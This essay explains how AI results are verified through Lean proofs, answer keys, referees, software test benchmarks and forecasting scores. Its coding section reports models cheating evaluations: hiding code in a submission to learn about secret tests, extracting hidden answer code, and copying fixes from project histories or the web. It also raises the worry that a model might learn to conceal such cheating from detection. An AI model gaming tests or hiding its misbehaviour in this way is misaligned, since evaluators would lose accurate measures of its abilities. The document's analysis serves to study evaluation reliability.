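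The formal proof may also differ from the paper published with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked for a translation into Lean. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 it gives −1 and the original expression gives 1. ChatGPT returned a valid Lean proof based on the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean verified the theorem, but the proof they had submitted is still wrong.

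Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes. For example, one estimate in the paper requires four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest result in the Lean code requires five and is therefore weaker. They claim only that the Lean code doesn't show the paper is right, not that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

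How much this matters depends on what someone wants to check. The Lean proof is enough to show an evaluator that an AI system can prove the theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly in Lean. But it doesn't establish that the estimates in the paper are correct, so a mathematician who wants to use one in her own work has to check it herself.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithful translation is, in general, harder than the halting problem, because ordinary mathematical writing is ambiguous and no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity. This rules out a program that always translates correctly, but it does not show how often translations go wrong in practice. Many theorems have short statements in standard terms, which experts can check by reading.

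### Answer keys, formal proofs and referees

Most tests of mathematical ability use a much simpler check than Lean. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems published by the research organisation Epoch AI, a program compares the system's answers with an answer key. Each problem has a definite answer, often a large number. But somebody has to write the problems and work out the answers, and they can make mistakes. In June 2026, Epoch AI published a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

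If each of those errors had made the stored answer wrong, a perfect solver would have scored only 58% on the original version. The real effect was presumably smaller, since an error in a problem need not change its answer. But errors on this scale matter more as systems improve. A faulty key barely changes the score of a system that solves 5% of the problems, but when a system solves nearly all of them, most of its apparent mistakes may be errors in the key. Checking against a key also can't show whether a correct answer came from a sound argument or a lucky guess, though a large number is hard to guess.

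A referee, by contrast, reads the whole argument. In February 2026, OpenAI attempted ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof, which asked for complete proofs in specialised fields. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs, unlike short competition answers, are hard to verify without expert review. Such reviews take a lot of work. When an OpenAI model attempted the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, three former medallists graded its proofs. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had doubted that developers could train models on such problems. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes his reason: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those".

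Referees struggled with long proofs well before AI systems wrote any. Tom Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, that consisted of hundreds of pages and extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, the referees could not certify the whole proof after years of work, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Harald Helfgott claimed in 2013 to have proved that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. His first version had problems, and the argument eventually grew to more than 500 pages. It was formally verified in November 2026.

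Formalizing proofs also gives some idea of the errors referees miss. The proof of the theorem classifying finite simple groups takes up tens of thousands of pages, and according to Quanta Magazine, no person had fully understood it. In late 2026, the startup Axiom Math announced a formal version and reported finding 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way. All were minor and correctable. The count is the company's own, and we can't calculate an error rate without knowing how many papers it examined. The result suggests that refereed mathematics contains many small errors but that its main conclusions are quite reliable.

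Until recently, the main drawback of formal proofs was that they could take experts years to write. AI systems have made this much faster, although not every attempt has gone well. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with about 13 million lines of code that a group of AI agents had written in 11 days. According to Quanta Magazine, experts concluded that this attempt had succeeded. By November, Anthropic said that it could do the same job in 30 hours.

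Answer keys, referees and formal proofs differ most as checks once a system is better than people. An answer key covers only problems that somebody has already solved. Referees can assess a new proof only if they can follow it. With a formal proof, people have to understand the statement but not the argument. Referees are still useful because they can say whether a result is interesting and whether its methods might help elsewhere, which the other two checks don't address.

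### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model that had worked on Navier–Stokes, far more proofs than mathematicians could read. The manuscripts covered 372 groups of results in most areas of mathematics, and many resolved problems that had been open for decades. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, which it sells to the public.

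Only some of the manuscripts came with a formal proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) reported formal proofs for 127 of the 372 solved problems, or 34%. A few days later, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gave a figure of 42%. OpenAI had promised to add more formal proofs, which may explain the difference. By both counts, most results lacked one, so judging their correctness depended on human readers or on checks that OpenAI had not published.

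OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 more because of problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the sign error, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) attributes the discovery to outside experts.

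*New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) points out that the three withdrawn manuscripts were among those without Lean proofs. This is to be expected, since Lean's kernel catches mistakes like a sign error that breaks an argument. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts make up about 2% of the total, but this is not a good estimate of the error rate, because few people had read the rest. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but that some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. He was mainly worried about the results without a Lean proof.

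For the results that do have a formal proof, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that they matched. The work this takes varies greatly. One of the most striking manuscripts concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under the Riemann hypothesis, all the zeros that matter lie on a single line. Mathematicians had previously been able to exclude zeros only from a thin, narrowing part of the strip around that line. The manuscript claims to exclude them from a quarter of the strip.

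The theorem's proof takes up 199 pages, but its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the zeta function in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Leech and colleagues conclude that there is little room for a misleading statement. Other people have rerun the check. An expert can therefore be confident that the theorem is true after reading nine lines and a few well-known definitions, even if she can't follow the 199 pages. This is probably the best available example of how people can check work that is beyond them. This kind of check depends on the statement being short and on mathematicians having already agreed on the definitions.

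The manuscripts are less useful for measuring how good the model is. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and claimed results on 372, or about 9%. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI regards 63% of those as fully solved, which lowers the rate to just under 6%. Mathematicians had not solved the problems either, so these percentages don't show that the model is worse than they are. To compare the two, we would need to know how hard people had tried and which problems the model failed to solve. OpenAI did not release a list of those failures, and Sutherland argued that it should.

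It also matters whether a problem was really unsolved. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that "open" there only meant that he did not know of a solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had done a useful literature search, finding existing papers that Bloom had missed. A proof checker would have accepted those solutions too, since it checks only whether a proof is valid, not whether it is new.

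Finally, a correct and original theorem may still be unimportant. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a Lean expert, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof. By Leech and colleagues' count, the model's claimed solutions cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking, so the ranking is also a judgment.

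Practical value is no easier to measure. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of the results, but he expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses for them, including practical ones. Whether he is right depends partly on how many of the proofs people come to understand, and Lean can't help much with that. Deciding which theorems are worth proving is a matter of research taste.

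## Software tests, and the two ways they err

Most measurements of how well AI systems write software depend on tests, short programs that run the new code and compare what it does with what it should do. Running a test is as mechanical as checking a formal proof, but a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try, rather than every possible input as a proof does.

### What a unit test checks

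A unit test runs one small part of a program on a chosen input. Suppose the task is to write a function that identifies leap years. The tests might require "yes" for 2024 and "no" for 2023. A function that only checks whether the year is divisible by 4 passes both tests but wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. A third test, for 1900, would catch this mistake, but not a function that looks the year up in a hand-typed list ending in 2030. That function works for now, but nobody would want to maintain it. Tests can also fail good code. If they call a function named `is_leap` and the task never mentioned that name, a correct function named `leap_year` fails all of them.

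SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability after OpenAI published it in 2024, uses tests like these. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the procedure. Each of the 500 problems comes from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The AI system receives a description of a bug or missing feature, along with the project's code from before the fix or addition. It then writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A program runs two sets of tests that the system has not seen. The first set fails on the old code and should pass if the patch solves the problem. The second set already passes and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken anything those tests cover. The patch counts as a success only if every test passes.

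The project needs code that works in every case that matters and that other programmers can understand and change later, and passing the tests is a proxy for this.

### Bad work that passes

In March 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often patches that pass these tests would satisfy a project's maintainers, the programmers who decide which changes it accepts. Four active maintainers from three of the 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models and decided whether they would merge each one, meaning add it to the project's code. They also reviewed 47 patches by human programmers, all of which the projects had already merged. METR did not tell the maintainers where any particular patch came from.

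The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR attributes the rejection of the other 32% to noise in the maintainers' decisions and corrects for it by dividing the acceptance rate for AI patches by 0.68. If a model's patches pass the tests on 60 out of 100 problems and the maintainers would merge 34 of them, the raw gap is 26 points. The correction raises the acceptance rate to 34%/0.68 = 50%, which reduces the gap to 10 points. The automatic score needs no correction because all the human patches passed the tests.

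In the study, the average gap between the test pass rate and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 points before the correction and 24.2 points after it. The underlying averages can be calculated from these figures. The correction divides the raw acceptance rate, M, by 0.68, so M/0.68 − M = 10.7 points and M is about 23%. The models passed the tests on about 58% of the problems, and the maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the correction. Using the corrected rate, a little over 40% of the patches that passed were not good enough to merge. METR summarizes this share as roughly half.

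The 68% is the least certain number here because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%. Using those two values in the same calculation gives gaps of about 16 and 30 points respectively, so the tests overstated the models' success considerably in either case. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, since their projects had already merged them. That would have raised the 68% and made the gap look larger than it is.

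The maintainers rejected some patches because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, faults that the tests had missed. They rejected others that worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests were never meant to measure. The acceptance rate barely rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to having only stylistic faults. A later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, mainly improved the style.

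METR also converted the results into time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when measured by the tests, but about 8 minutes when measured by the maintainers' decisions. The exact values are uncertain because most problems in the benchmark are of similar length and METR had to extrapolate, but METR considers the large difference between them robust.

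It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The automatic score rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR looked only at models that were the best of their time, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable patches. Each model had one attempt and never saw the maintainers' comments, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the stylistic faults. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and later models may do better. The study is good evidence that a test score of 60% did not mean that 60% of a model's patches were ready to use, but it does not show how much more work the patches needed.

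In METR's *Research Update*, a smaller study from 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, only four of which had passed the tests, and found none ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of those four, on tasks that had taken the original programmers 1.3 hours on average. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. Both projects have unusually high standards, so the same patches might have been acceptable elsewhere.

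### Good work that fails

In an audit of SWE-bench Verified published in February 2026, OpenAI looked for the opposite error. It picked the 138 problems that o3, an older OpenAI model, did not consistently solve in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced software engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of at least 82 of the problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow and accepted only one particular way of solving the problem. One task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python's type hints. The tests tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description did not mention, so a patch without a function of that name failed however well it worked. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things that were not in the description. One such problem came from a patch that fixed three bugs in a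 mathematical function. The description covered only one, but the tests covered all three. Models often fixed the bug described and failed because of the other two.

Narrow tests reward agreement with whoever wrote the original patch, just as the grandmasters' grades for chess programs reward agreement with the grandmasters. As a result, these tests can fail a solution that is better than the original.

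If no honest solution could pass the 82 flawed problems and the rest were sound, a perfect programmer would score 83.6% on the benchmark. The best reported score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, so the models may have been close to this limit. A score above the limit would also be suspicious, because a model trained on the answers can pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not clearly request. The model's reasoning contained information about the parameter that it had memorized from the project's release notes. Models by Anthropic and Google could also reproduce some of the original patches.

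OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5–10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". But SWE-Bench Pro had similar problems. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 as suspicious. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of all the public tasks. Software engineers who examined the same 286 judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

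Some of those tasks had the opposite fault, with tests so thin that incomplete work could pass. The engineers considered this the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. Excluding these cases, 23% to 25% of tasks had faults that mostly penalise good work. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent audit, found a reasonably close figure, with 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable. The best score on the public tasks had meanwhile reached 80.3%. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests were thin or because the models guessed, remembered or copied the expected solution.

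METR's study found a lower error rate than these audits, mainly because the samples were chosen differently. Its maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem, or 3.7%. OpenAI deliberately audited problems that a good model kept failing, where faulty tests are more common. METR took its rejected patches from a pilot and a later check, and did not select for problems that were hard to pass. METR's sample is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for its error rate extends to about 19%.

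The two studies also measured different things. OpenAI examined whether the tests would reject a good solution if someone wrote one, while METR examined whether a particular rejected patch was good. The same tests look less reliable as a model improves, because a larger share of their rejections is wrong. Suppose 82 of the 500 problems have tests that reject every correct solution, and the other tests make no mistakes. If a model writes correct patches for half of all problems, the tests reject 250 bad patches and 41 good ones, so 14% of the rejections are wrong. If a model is correct 95% of the time, the tests reject 25 bad patches and about 78 good ones, so about three quarters of the rejections are wrong.

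The errors in the two directions can also hide each other. Let c be the share of problems for which a model writes a good patch, r the share of good patches that the tests reject, and a the share of bad patches that they accept. The model's score is then

score = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)a.

With r = 16% and a = 20%, a model that is right half the time scores 42% + 10% = 52%, only two points above its true success rate. A model that is right 95% of the time scores about 81%. A 45-point rise in the true success rate therefore raises the score by only 29 points.

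### Cheating the tests

The errors described so far are accidents of how people wrote the tests, but a capable system can also look for ways to pass without doing the task. One of the simplest is to copy the solution, because the solutions to many benchmark problems are public. Epoch AI cuts off network access during its evaluations and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

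Cheating can make a measurement almost meaningless. In June 2026, before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) tried to measure the model's time horizon on METR's own software tasks. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task as intended. In one case, the model hid code in a preliminary submission, and that code revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

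The result depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none given |

The estimates differ so much because the verdicts on a few long tasks largely determine the time horizon. METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, and the horizon is the length at which the curve falls to 50%. If the model succeeds on most of the few long tasks, the curve reaches 50% only at lengths far beyond any task that METR can measure reliably. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

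Each of the three treatments has some merit. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the goal is to measure how often the model does the job it was given. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the resulting 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. But this treatment assumes that the model could not have solved those tasks honestly, which may be false. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids that assumption but biases the result if the model cheats most on tasks it finds hard. Counting cheating as success measures the ability to pass by any means. That ability matters for security, but the resulting 270 hours is a poor estimate of how much programming the model can do.

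METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and other scores OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, and METR reports that this did not change its conclusions.

An audit by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, shows how an evaluator might settle such a dispute. According to Hyrax (2026), Cursor found that 63% of the successful solutions by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro relied on a fix that the model had looked up in the project's history or on the web. The model scored 87.1%, and counting the looked-up fixes as failures would have lowered its score to about 32%. When Cursor blocked access to the fixes and reran the benchmark, the model scored 73.0%. It could evidently solve most of the problems for which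 it had looked up the fix, so counting those solutions as failures would have greatly understated its ability. The 73.0% may still be too high, because blocking access does not remove fixes that the model remembers from training.

Closing the loophole and running the test again works only for cheating that evaluators have noticed. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR also said that a later model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators therefore can't tell whether a lower rate of detected cheating reflects less cheating or better concealment unless they can independently estimate how much they miss.

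### How objective code is as a domain

People often call programming an objective domain, and Wei and Karpathy both expect fast progress there because programs can check the results. Whether a patch passes a given set of tests is objective, but how reliably the result shows that the patch is good depends on how well the test writers anticipated good and bad solutions.

Some claims about code need very little judgment of this kind. Timing two equivalent programs shows which is faster. A claim that a program has no security holes is hard to check, like other claims that something is absent. Experts largely have to judge whether other programmers will find the code easy to maintain, at least until those programmers have worked with it for a few years. An AI system could be superhuman at writing fast code and mediocre at writing maintainable code, and a single coding score would not show this.

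Training may widen such differences, because developers commonly use tests as a training signal, called a verifiable reward. METR's 2025 study suggests that this could make models better at what the tests measure, and at cheating the tests, without making their code correspondingly more useful. In the same study, models also made partial progress on documentation and style, so the skills that tests do not measure might improve at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

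Nobody seems to have repeated METR's study of maintainers with models from late 2026. The closest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. More than 20 maintainers helped to design it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, it combines hidden tests with grading criteria written by maintainers, which cover behaviour, style and the project's conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports 81% fewer false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, but this is the company's own figure. LLM Reference's *FrontierCode Main* lists a score of 54.6 in October 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the 100 hardest tasks. That score combines test results with code quality, so it isn't the percentage of patches that maintainers would merge and can't be compared directly with METR's 33%.

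Other evidence from late 2026 is more about work in general than about code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of real research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. A model with a true 50% horizon of 11 hours should do better than that on tasks of the kind used to measure the horizon, but these tasks were of a different kind. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes such gaps to selection, because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and these tend to be tidier than ordinary work. This is plausible, although real tasks may also be harder for other reasons, such as missing background information.

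Two further results are consistent with this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), added longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. Neither result isolates the effect of the scoring method, because the tasks changed along with it. To isolate it, researchers would have to run the tests on a current model's patches and have maintainers review the same patches, as METR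 did, and preferably let the model revise them after the first review.

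## Forecasts scored against what happened

Evaluators can check a forecast against what happened, without having to anticipate how it might fail, as people who write software tests must do for a program. But someone still has to word the question so that the event gives a clear answer, and this can go wrong. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, annulled 30 of the 327 questions in a tournament it ran for AI systems in early 2026.

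Most forecasts are probabilities, and a single event can't show whether a probability was right. If a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, her forecast may still have been right. Evaluators therefore score each forecast with a scoring rule, a formula that compares the stated probability with what happened, and average the scores over many forecasts.

### How the Brier score works

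A common scoring rule for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and the outcome:

Brier score = (p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time.

Suppose Anna gives a 70% chance of rain on Saturday and Ben gives 60%. If it rains, Anna scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and Ben scores 0.16. If it stays dry, Anna scores 0.49 and Ben scores 0.36.

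The Brier score is proper, which means that forecasters get the best expected score by being honest. To see why, suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of an event is q but states p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

She can't change the second term on the right. The first term is zero if she states what she believes and positive otherwise. A rule that used the plain distance between p and o would not be proper. Under it, someone who believes the chance of rain is 70% has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.4p, so she would do best to claim that rain is certain.

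The same equation holds if q is the true chance of the event instead of the forecaster's belief. Then (p − q)² is the part of the score due to her error, and q(1 − q) is the part nobody could have avoided. If the true chance of rain is 70%, Anna's expected score is 0.21 and Ben's is 0.22. Anna's forecast is perfect and Ben's is off by ten percentage points, but an evaluator would need about 320 such forecasts before a 95% confidence interval around the difference in their average scores excluded zero.

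### Why forecasters have to answer the same questions

A raw score depends heavily on how hard the questions were. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that a perfect hit rate is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. Brier scores also depend on difficulty. A forecaster who knows the exact chance of every event will average about 0.01 on events with a 99% chance and 0.25 on coin tosses. An average of 0.1 could therefore come from a bad forecaster answering easy questions or a superb one answering hard questions.

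Evaluators solve this by comparing forecasters who answered the same questions. Metaculus does so with a head-to-head score based on logarithms:

score = 100 × ln(a / b),

where a and b are the probabilities that the two sides gave to what happened. A hard question lowers both a and b, so its difficulty largely cancels out. The rule is also proper, but it punishes confident mistakes much more severely than the Brier score does. If a team of people gives an event 95% and a team of bots gives it 85%, the bots lose 11 points if it happens and gain 110 if it doesn't.

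A head-to-head score, like an Elo rating, shows which side is better, but not how good either side is in absolute terms.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

Metaculus has run several such comparisons between AI systems and its Pro Forecasters, whom it selects for their excellent records on the platform. In the spring 2026 tournament, ten Pro Forecasters answered 99 questions that the bots also answered, such as what petrol would cost in the United States in April. A bot is usually a large language model with software that searches for news, prompts the model for several forecasts and combines them. Metaculus picked the ten best of 173 bots by their results on other questions. Picking them by their results on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those.

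For each question, Metaculus combined the ten bot forecasts into one team forecast and the ten professional forecasts into another. According to Metaculus, the bot team's average score was −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval of −4.87 to 2.37. In the second quarter of 2025, bots had scored −20.03 on 93 questions, with an interval of −28.63 to −11.41. On yes-or-no questions, bots would score roughly −20 if they gave 65% to an outcome that the professionals gave 80%, and roughly −1.25 if they gave it 79%.

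The professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot, although the differences were within the margin of error. The best single bot scored −4.51 against the professional team, so the bots' near-draw with that team came partly from combining several of them. The bots may also have had a small timing advantage, because the professionals had three days for each question and the bots forecast in the last hour and a half.

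The interval shows how many questions it would take to confirm a gap of 1.25 points. It extends 3.62 points on either side of the average, and its width shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. To bring 3.62 down to 1.25, the number of questions has to grow by a factor of

(3.62 / 1.25)² ≈ 8.4,

from 99 to roughly 800. As with games of chess, that gives only about an even chance of a clear result when the true gap is 1.25 points. An 80% chance takes about 1,650 questions. At three tournaments a year with about 100 shared questions each, even 800 questions would take nearly three years, and developers would have replaced the bots long before then. By contrast, about 20 questions would have been enough to detect the gap of 20 points in 2025.

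The gap between the bots and the professionals narrowed further in the following tournament. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports a score of −0.26 for the bot team. Only four of the ten professionals beat every bot. The p-value was 0.935, meaning that if the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large 93.5% of the time.

This is weaker evidence of equality than the spring result, although it looks stronger. A gap of 0.26 points with that p-value implies a confidence interval of roughly −6.5 to 6, which is wider than the one in spring. Showing that two forecasters are about equally good requires a narrow interval around zero, which a high p-value doesn't guarantee.

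Some bot makers also found a way to raise their scores without forecasting better. On numeric questions, forecasters spread their probability over a range and are scored on how much of it they put very close to the result. One question asked how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month. The answer had to be a whole number, and according to Metaculus, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none in between. People couldn't easily do the same, because they had to draw their forecasts by clicking on a screen. Metaculus now converts such questions, when it spots them, to a format that removes the advantage.

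### Parity on ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. It uses two kinds of yes-or-no questions. "Dataset" questions are generated automatically from sources such as economic statistics and share prices, and "market" questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Epoch AI notes that a model can't have learned the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the model makes its forecast. This is an advantage over benchmarks whose solutions are public.

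In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The best, from the startup Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. The systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16, so the evidence that they had caught up was weaker. Cassi's system was also the first named system to beat the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters in preliminary results. The Institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill, since doing well on dataset questions mostly depends on looking up a lot of data.

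The main problem with this comparison is that the superforecasters last took part in 2024. The AI systems have answered newer questions, so the Institute uses statistics to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and has an interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. The Institute itself says the estimate becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

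A second problem is that on market questions, the system can see the current market price and could simply repeat it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared entrants' scores with what they would have scored by repeating that price. By 11 August, ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none did clearly better after a correction for the number of tests. Without that correction, 527 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about 26 false positives even if no forecaster differed from the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest to beating the price.

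If this analysis is right, parity on market questions could mean that both sides are about as good as the market, which a program can match by copying its prices. Good Judgment suspects in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that some entrants do this. A system that copies prices well is useful, but it can't replace the people whose bets set them. Questions without a public price would better test a system's own skill.

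Other features of ForecastBench favour the humans. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that the benchmark compares a single AI system with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than any one member's forecast. This objection applies less to Cassi's system, which combines several models.

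### What one cup of fifty questions can show

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. On 5 September 2026, a bot won it for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, bots also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth. Jeffrey Liang, who developed the winning bot, estimated he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. His bot beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

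The win is weaker evidence than the near-draw with the professionals, though it attracted more attention, because a cup has only about fifty questions. Suppose one entrant is better than another by an average of 1.25 points per question, and the gap between their scores varies from question to question as much as it did for the two teams in the spring comparison. The weaker entrant will still be ahead after fifty questions about 31% of the time. With many strong entrants, the winner was probably both good and lucky. Astral Codex Ten reported that only two of the ten best people in the spring cup were in the top ten again midway through the summer cup, and that one of the spring's best bots had dropped to 40th.

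If the strongest entrants were all equally skilled and half of them were bots, a bot would win half of all cups, and bots would take at least three of the top five places half of the time. The September result is therefore what we should expect from equally good competitors, and it doesn't show that bots are ahead of people. It is good evidence that bots now belong among the strongest entrants, since bots as weak as those of 2025 would rarely have done so well.

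The people who enter the cup are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the forecasting startup Preseen, describes such wins by bots as more like exhibition results than wins in strict head-to-head contests. The cup also gives more points to entrants whose forecasts are close to the right answer for longer. That probably helps bots, which can update fifty forecasts every day without getting tired.

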